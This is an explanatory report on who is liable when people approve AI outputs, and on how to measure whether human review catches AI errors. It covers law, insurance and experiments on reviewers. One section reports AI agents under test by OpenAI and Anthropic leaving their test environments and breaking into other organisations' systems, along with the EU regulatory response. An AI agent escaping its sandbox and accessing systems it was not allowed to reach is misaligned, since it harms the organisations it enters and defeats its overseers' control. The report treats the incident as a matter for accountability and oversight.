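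Employers sometimes defend themselves by showing that the worker broke a rule the employer had taught and enforced. That defence would fail in the lockout case because the worker followed the written procedure. The penalties are modest. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a single serious violation and about ten times that for a wilful or repeated one.

Britain puts more of the burden on the employer. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a prosecutor has to show only that the employer exposed someone to a risk, not that anyone was hurt. The employer then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk, and a signature on an AI draft is weak evidence of that.

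### When the product is defective

Someone who sues the maker of a product generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States the defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. The maker usually replies that a human in control should have prevented the accident, so the main question in these cases is often how much a human's mistake reduces the maker's liability.

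*Benavides v. Tesla* is the leading American example. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

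McGee admitted his mistake and settled with the families separately. The families argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot to work on roads it was not suited to and had not warned drivers adequately. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video that the judge mentioned before the trial. Tesla had staged the footage and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". If a company advertises its human supervisor as a formality, it will find it harder to blame that supervisor later.

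On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set compensation at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends such cases, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

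Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In July the Chamber filed a brief arguing that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with non-standard features. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues more narrowly that punitive damages are for reprehensible conduct, which it thinks Tesla did not commit, and notes that the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

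That objection concerns the $200 million. Even if it succeeds, Tesla could still owe the $42.6 million, and other juries could find both a careless human and a badly designed product at fault. This verdict differs from the outcome in Tempe, where the safety driver was the only person convicted.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU has rewritten its product-liability law with software in mind. EU countries must put the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive originally applied to products put on the market "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out products first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Products put on the market before 9 December stay under the old directive of 1985, so for some years the law that applies to an accident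 may depend on when the software went on the market.

The new EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, on its own or as an online service. Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether it was one. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems among the products covered. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the developer's representative in the EU. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

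The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their damage, but they do not have to show that the developer was careless. With AI this could be very hard to prove, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) therefore identifies the new disclosure duties and presumptions of defect as major changes. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. Developers also remain liable for defects caused by their own later updates.

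A human's approval does little to reduce the developer's liability under these rules. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the developer still owes the injured person the full amount, and can try to recover some of it from whoever made the mistake. A court can reduce the payment only for the injured person's own fault. If the *Benavides* crash had happened in Europe under these rules and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed all the compensation and would have had to recover McGee's share from him. But European courts rarely award punitive damages.

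The lockout case shows two limits of the directive. It covers injury and damage to private property and private data, but a factory cannot use it to recover losses from stopped production or the cost of repairing a machine used only for business. The directive's introductory text also excludes information from the meaning of "product", so nobody can bring a product-liability claim over the contents of an e-book. How this exclusion applies to an AI that drafts procedures is less clear, because the AI is software but the faulty procedure is text. A worker's lawyer would say the software was defective because it leaves out hazards too often, while the developer's lawyer would say the injury came from information. Courts will have to decide, and the worker's argument seems better when the seller marketed the product for writing safety procedures.

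### Professionals and executives who sign

Lawyers, doctors and engineers owe duties of their own, and courts judge them by the standard of a reasonably competent member of their profession. A patient who sues over a wrong dose must show that the doctor fell below that standard and that this caused the injury. If the dose came from an AI, the court examines the doctor's decision to approve it. Professionals who sign something are assuring others that they have used their own judgment, so it is difficult for them to argue afterwards that the software made the decision.

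Courts have been strict with lawyers on this point. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment dispute, the lawyer Amir Mostafavi filed an opening brief at the California Court of Appeal in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He said that he had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and filed the result without reading it through, and that he had not known the program might invent cases.

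In September 2025 the court fined him $10,000 and sent its opinion to the state bar. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. The court published the opinion, so it binds trial courts throughout California. The judges also refused to award the other side its legal costs, partly because those lawyers had not noticed the fabricated cases either. The fine did not require proof that the false citations changed the result of the appeal, which the client lost despite having done nothing wrong.

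Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank, insurer or other regulated firm has a written statement of the areas they run, so it is clear in advance which executive is accountable for each area. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can fine the manager personally if it shows that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A junior employee's approval would be a weak defence for a manager who had decided how many AI outputs that employee must approve.

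The regulators have used this power after a technology failure that did not involve AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many then could not use their accounts properly. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that TSB's main supplier gave the bank enough assurance that it was ready to run the platform. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's word that its product is accurate could face much the same criticism.

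At the start of 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which also enforces the regime, had no separate senior role for AI and no plan to write AI-specific rules. It held that senior managers already answer for AI in the areas they run. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and asked the regulator to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers. The committee had a point, because although "reasonable steps" is a fair test, managers have to guess what it requires for a system whose errors nobody can fully predict.

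### What the EU's AI Act requires of human oversight

Under the EU's AI Act, duties for "high-risk" AI systems apply before anyone gets hurt. The Act's penalties are fines, so an injured person cannot get compensation through it. Article 14 applies mainly to the "provider", roughly the developer, and Article 26 to the deploying organisation.

A provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in 2026, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

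- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

A stricter rule for some biometric identification systems requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

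The deploying organisation's main duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system's use and tell the provider and the authorities.

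These duties cover most of what an operator needs before it is fair to blame them. Article 14 provides for knowledge of the system and a way to stop it, and Article 26 adds training and authority, but neither mentions time to check outputs. A regulator could read "necessary support" to include a manageable workload, but an organisation could give a trained, authorised employee far too many outputs to check and still claim to have complied. Paperwork is another weak point, because companies tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

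Under Article 26, approval by the wrong person may be a breach even if the output was correct and nobody was hurt. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect in July 2026.

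| Type of high-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists, for example in employment, education or biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through new requirements under the EU's separate machinery law |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

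Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore still buy exempt systems well into the 2030s.

The lockout draft would probably never count as high-risk, because an AI that writes documents on request is not a component of the machine, and writing factory procedures is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Organisations that use any AI system, including this one, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", although the Omnibus weakened this duty and does not require them to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

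Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A breach of the Act may still help a claimant. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

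### The Commission's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. These duties already apply, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its first difficult case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three organisations. Each company was both developer and deployer, and no outside operator had approved anything, so if anyone is accountable, it is the company that ran the tests.

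OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Reuters and others relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. A finding against either company could bring a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

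Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. On a plain reading, a company does not yet have duties under the Act for a model it is still testing.

But the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another organisation's systems is in the real world, though nobody intended the test to take place there. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, told MLex that the Act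 cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

The companies have the simpler argument from the text, because the exemption depends on whether the model was on the market and the Act is unclear about what happens if a test goes wrong. But the exemption makes little sense if it still applies after the test has reached people who never agreed to take part. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. He also thought the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately gave companies too little legal certainty.

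The dispute concerns only the AI Act. Whatever the Commission decides, the organisations whose systems the agents entered could still sue the developer for negligence. They would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused them a loss. A fine would go to public funds, so it would not pay for their repairs.

### What contracts do to the bill

A court's judgment decides who owes the injured person. Contracts between the companies then often decide who ends up paying.

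Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also tend to exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and to make the customer responsible for checking AI outputs. Suppose the factory pays $30,000 a year for its AI tool, and a visiting contractor follows the faulty procedure and wins $900,000 from the factory. Under a typical cap, the factory could recover at most $30,000 from the vendor. This limit would apply even if the vendor had known about the defect and kept quiet, unless the contract or local law makes an exception for such conduct.

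The cap does not bind the injured contractor, who never agreed to it and may sue the vendor directly. The EU directive also forbids developers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Caps are therefore most effective against claims by the deploying organisation.

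Contracts can also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Large AI developers, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over AI outputs. These do not cover injuries caused by an output. Many contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's use of the product.

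Such a clause could be expensive for the lockout factory. The injured worker cannot sue the factory for negligence but can sue the AI vendor. If the vendor loses and the factory has promised to indemnify it, the vendor can claim the damages from the factory. Many American states enforce an employer's express promise to indemnify, despite the rule that protects employers from their own employees' claims. The factory would then pay for the same injury twice, through workers' compensation and through the contract, although the worker would usually have to repay some of the compensation from the damages.

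A small manufacturer may not be able to change a large vendor's terms, but it can read the indemnity before using the product for a safety procedure. A larger customer can ask for a higher liability cap for bodily injury and damage to live systems, and ask the vendor to warrant its measured error rates in the contract. If a vendor advertises accuracy but refuses to put any figure in the contract, the customer can consider that refusal when deciding how much to rely on the product.

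### What insurers will and won't cover

For years, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so an ordinary liability policy might cover an AI accident by default. Insurers began to change this in 2025. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broad exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

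Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, made a more widespread change. From January 2026 it offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuring outsiders or damaging their property. One version removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add an exclusion, so two factories with apparently similar policies may have very different protection.

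Human approval may not restore cover. American courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. If a supervisor approved the AI's procedure and a visiting contractor was hurt, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI regardless of who signed. The factory would reply that the injury arose from a bad procedure, and that supervisors could approve bad procedures before AI was involved. Until courts rule on the new wording, a business with such an exclusion in its policy should ask the insurer in writing how it treats AI drafts that a person has reviewed.

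The injured employee is in a better position than the contractor, since workers' compensation is a separate, compulsory insurance. The employee's claim against the AI vendor is less secure, because a small vendor might be unable to pay a large judgment if its insurance policy excludes AI.

Some insurers sell the cover that others are removing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back a policy from Armilla, a Canadian company, that covers certain losses if an AI system's performance falls well below the level Armilla measured before offering cover. The business therefore has to reduce the errors it already knew about or bear their cost. For example, a chatbot that has always been wrong 5% of the time would not trigger a payment just by making another mistake of the usual kind.

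## Testing whether human review catches errors

Armilla's policy depends on measuring the AI system before the cover starts. An organisation that has people check AI outputs can measure those checks too, and it probably depends heavily on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which traces where errors enter the work of AI agents, cites research on 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

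### The residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of outputs still wrong after human review. It depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- d, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects
- f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils

The wrong outputs that slip past the reviewer make up e(1−d) of the total. The correct outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones make up (1−e)f. Together they give:

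residual error rate = e(1−d) + (1−e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e, so review helps only if e(1−d) + (1−e)f is less than e. This simplifies to e·d > (1−e)·f, which means the reviewer must remove more errors than they add.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate, e, is 2% and the reviewer catches half of the errors. In every 100 outputs, the reviewer removes one error but could spoil any of the 98 correct outputs, so the share they spoil, f, has to stay below about 1%. If a better model cuts e to 0.2%, f has to stay below about 0.1%. A reviewer who works as well as before can therefore start adding more errors than they remove.

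This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which they usually aren't. A supervisor who adds a pointless step to a lockout procedure does much less damage than one who misses the trapped air. When the harm from the two kinds of error differs that much, each side of the condition should be multiplied by the average harm of its errors.

### What happens when the volume rises

Suppose a company has five reviewers who each have six hours a day to check AI outputs. Together they have 1,800 minutes, or three minutes for each of 600 outputs. If the AI starts producing 10,000 outputs a day, they have about 11 seconds for each.

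| | 600 outputs a day | 10,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each output | 3 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Wrong outputs, if e is 2% | 12 | 200 |
| Errors missed, if d is 0.9 | About 1 | 20 |
| Errors missed, if d is 0.5 | 6 | 100 |

If d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the number of missed errors increases fivefold at either volume. If the rush causes that drop, the company goes from about one missed error a day to 100, although its output has grown only seventeenfold. It would need 84 reviewers to keep spending three minutes on each output.

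Hurried reviewers also introduce errors. If they damage 1% of the correct outputs, they add 98 errors to the 100 they miss. The total is 198, compared with 200 without review, so the company is paying for thirty hours of work a day to have two fewer errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how error detection depends on effort when the reviewer is an AI model. The model checked drafts containing planted errors and could look up lines of a company's financial statement one at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped so much because the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would have. People may behave differently, but a reviewer with 11 seconds should probably spend them on the line most likely to be wrong.

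The same experiment assumed that a lookup took three minutes and an undetected error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong. For the invented company, if each output takes three minutes to review, the error rate e is 2% and reviewers catch a share d of 0.9 of the errors, then each error caught takes about 167 minutes of reviewing. That is a lot of time to spend on a newsletter typo, but very little if it prevents the loss of an arm.

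### How often the AI is wrong

The value of e depends on the model and the task, so an organisation has to measure it for the system it uses. Models differ widely even in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly as a share of all those it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

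These rates can change e a great deal, though they are not themselves values of e. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60% of a company's questions. If one guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest and the other on only 4%, their error rates across all questions are about 24% and under 2%. A company that planned its review around the more cautious model and then switched to the other would have about fifteen times as many errors to catch, and the outputs might look no different.

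Two systems with nearly the same accuracy may need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a pair whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The second system may have given better clues about which of its outputs to doubt, but the figures don't show whether it did.

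### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced about 45%. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of this tendency, but even the very experienced radiologists in this experiment were prone to it.

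Nearly a quarter of those suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors are harder to catch, because people search less well when they seldom find anything. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewing an AI that is wrong 2% of the time is much closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

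A run of good outputs can also make reviewers less careful. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another paid less attention when rushing, because the work just had to get done. Such time pressure can build up unnoticed when AI speeds up drafting and nobody adds reviewers, as in software teams with a growing queue of changes to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests.

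Wrong AI outputs also tend to look right. A tired person's draft may contain crossings-out or a sentence that trails off where the writer was unsure, but an AI's draft is usually fluent throughout, as the lockout draft was. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers made a similar mistake when they assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

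Skill can fade over a longer period. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job removes the practice that keeps its operators good at it. They still have to step in when the automation fails, which is likely to be when the job is hardest. A reviewer who no longer writes lockout procedures may gradually forget what a complete one contains.

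Medicine has some early evidence of this. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. It compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier, so it can't prove that the AI caused the drop. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Even so, a fall of six percentage points is large enough that anyone relying on expert reviewers should check whether theirs are getting worse.

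### Supervising AI agents

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a controlled experiment on 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a planted defect, which the researchers called a silent defect. They had warned all participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

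The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, which makes d about 0.39. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the planted defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise the problem.

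After 79% of the misses, the programmers still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an organisation learns very little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure. Programmers who knew more about the subject did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true in factories, training in pneumatics would have helped the supervisor in the lockout case more than training in AI.

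A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive.

The overall detection rate of 39% is not a reliable general estimate of d. The rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so a different choice of defects would have given a different average. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

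A better display may help reviewers less than one would hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The employees made half of their 96 judgments with a standard log of the agent's steps and the other half with a new display that listed what the task required, what the agent had assumed and where the evidence was.

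Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement raised confidence. Some of those ticks were wrong because the display repeated the agent's own claims. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy, so the rise in misplaced confidence is the more useful finding for designers of review screens.

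People miss planted errors in human work as well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two trials with reviewers for scientific journals. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and a short training course helped only modestly. So a value of d around 0.3 may be fairly normal when people check long, complicated documents, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

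Other organisations cannot copy these numbers into their own formulas. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that empirical work on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Reviewers who know the equipment and would meet anyone injured by a missed error might do much better than laboratory volunteers, or they might do worse if they still have thirty documents to check at the end of a shift.

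### When the AI knows better than the reviewer

Some people object that it is more dangerous for a reviewer to overrule an AI that was right. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, a disagreement is more likely to be the reviewer's mistake, so a conscientious reviewer who overrules the AI every time they disagree will make the results worse.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) highlight another of its results, that combining the two reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person and increased it when the person was better. They infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes a little too far, because the meta-analysis measured the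 loss against what the better partner would have achieved alone. A hospital that buys a better AI could still get more accurate diagnoses than it had before, even if they are less accurate than the AI's own.

Reviewers can also become too suspicious. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes users who reject an otherwise accurate system after seeing it fail once. In the formula, that reaction raises f. It might also raise d, in which case the reviewer would catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

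Diagnosis is a striking recent example of an AI outperforming the people who might review it. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

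Suppose a hospital used the system for emergency cases like those, and a physician replaced its diagnosis whenever the two disagreed. The final diagnosis would then always be the physician's, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 47%. With e at 20%, review helps only if d is more than four times f, so the physician would have to be much more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis than to replace a right one with a wrong one.

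However, the study compared the AI with physicians and did not test physicians reviewing the AI, so it gives no value for d or f. The cases were also simulations, with no patient to examine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier version, says that a software "gatekeeper" invented plausible results when someone ordered a test that was missing from the original case. Medical journals choose cases partly because they are unusual, and a hospital would normally send the hardest ones to specialists, whom the study left out. The study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

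A Harvard-led study avoids some of these problems because it used records from real emergency-room patients. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the study compared an OpenAI model's diagnoses with those of physicians, and that the model did better. If results like these hold up in daily practice, a rule that the human always makes the final decision becomes hard to defend.

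The lockout case shows why these findings might not carry over to other work. A technician standing beside the machine can see an air line that is missing from every document the AI received. A reviewer who reasons less well than the AI from the same information can still be valuable if they have information the AI lacks. An organisation can find out whether review helps by testing the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, it would make sense to limit the reviewer to checking what they can see and the AI can't.

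### A practical test

Four measurements together give a reasonable picture of how well a review works. The organisation should take them at the normal workload and with the usual reviewers, because a test with a light workload and enthusiastic volunteers will make the review look better than it is.

#### Planted errors

Someone who isn't a reviewer takes a batch of AI outputs known to be correct, puts a known error into some of them, and mixes the batch into the ordinary queue. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch estimates d. The share of untouched outputs that come back wrong estimates f, since those outputs were correct before review. Airports run a similar test with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The person running the test has to keep a list of the planted errors and stop any that reviewers miss before the output is used, because a missed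 error could hurt somebody.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, d could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%.

The planted errors should also resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best tool found 71, and all of them together found 93. In all seven that the tools missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People who plant errors will naturally think of changing a number or swapping a name, so they may overlook omissions like the missing step that hurt the factory worker. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a tool that objected to everything could have scored well. Litvak also doesn't know how closely the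 planted errors match those in real papers.

Reviewers who know about the test may also try harder. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One explained that the results had made them suspect a trap. This suspicion seems to help, which is a good reason to plant errors permanently, but a single announced test will overstate d. Planting too many errors will also overstate d, because it makes errors less rare.

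#### A blind second review

A second reviewer checks a random sample of approved outputs without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This directly estimates the residual error rate, using real errors. Checking a sample of the AI's outputs before the first review estimates e, the AI's error rate before review, in the same way. For important work, the second reviewer should solve the problem before looking at the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't anchor their judgment.

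If the two reviewers check the same unreviewed batch separately, their results also give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, or 60%. If the same rate applies to all the errors, the first reviewer's 12 are 60% of the total, so there are 20. The two found 16 between them, which leaves four that both missed.

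This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. If neither reviewer knows pneumatics, both will miss the same hazards, agree with each other and conclude that almost none remain. Extra AI reviewers can have the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that amounted to about two independent votes once the researchers accounted for shared errors. It also describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which a human and an AI agent agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors, so the second reviewer may be the one who is wrong.

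Testing requires large samples when errors are rare. If a second reviewer checks 300 approved outputs and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. For the invented company with 10,000 outputs a day, that would be 100 errors a day.

#### The override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Most organisations could calculate it from their existing records, but on its own it doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a perfect reviewer would override 2% of outputs, but so would a reviewer who missed every error and wrongly overrode about one correct output in fifty. Many overrides are also harmless rewording.

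The override rate is much more informative alongside an independent estimate of e, because together they put an upper limit on d without the need for planted errors. Reviewers can't catch more errors than they override, so d can be no higher than the override rate divided by e. If a blind sample shows that 2% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers override only 0.3%, they are catching at most 15% of the errors.

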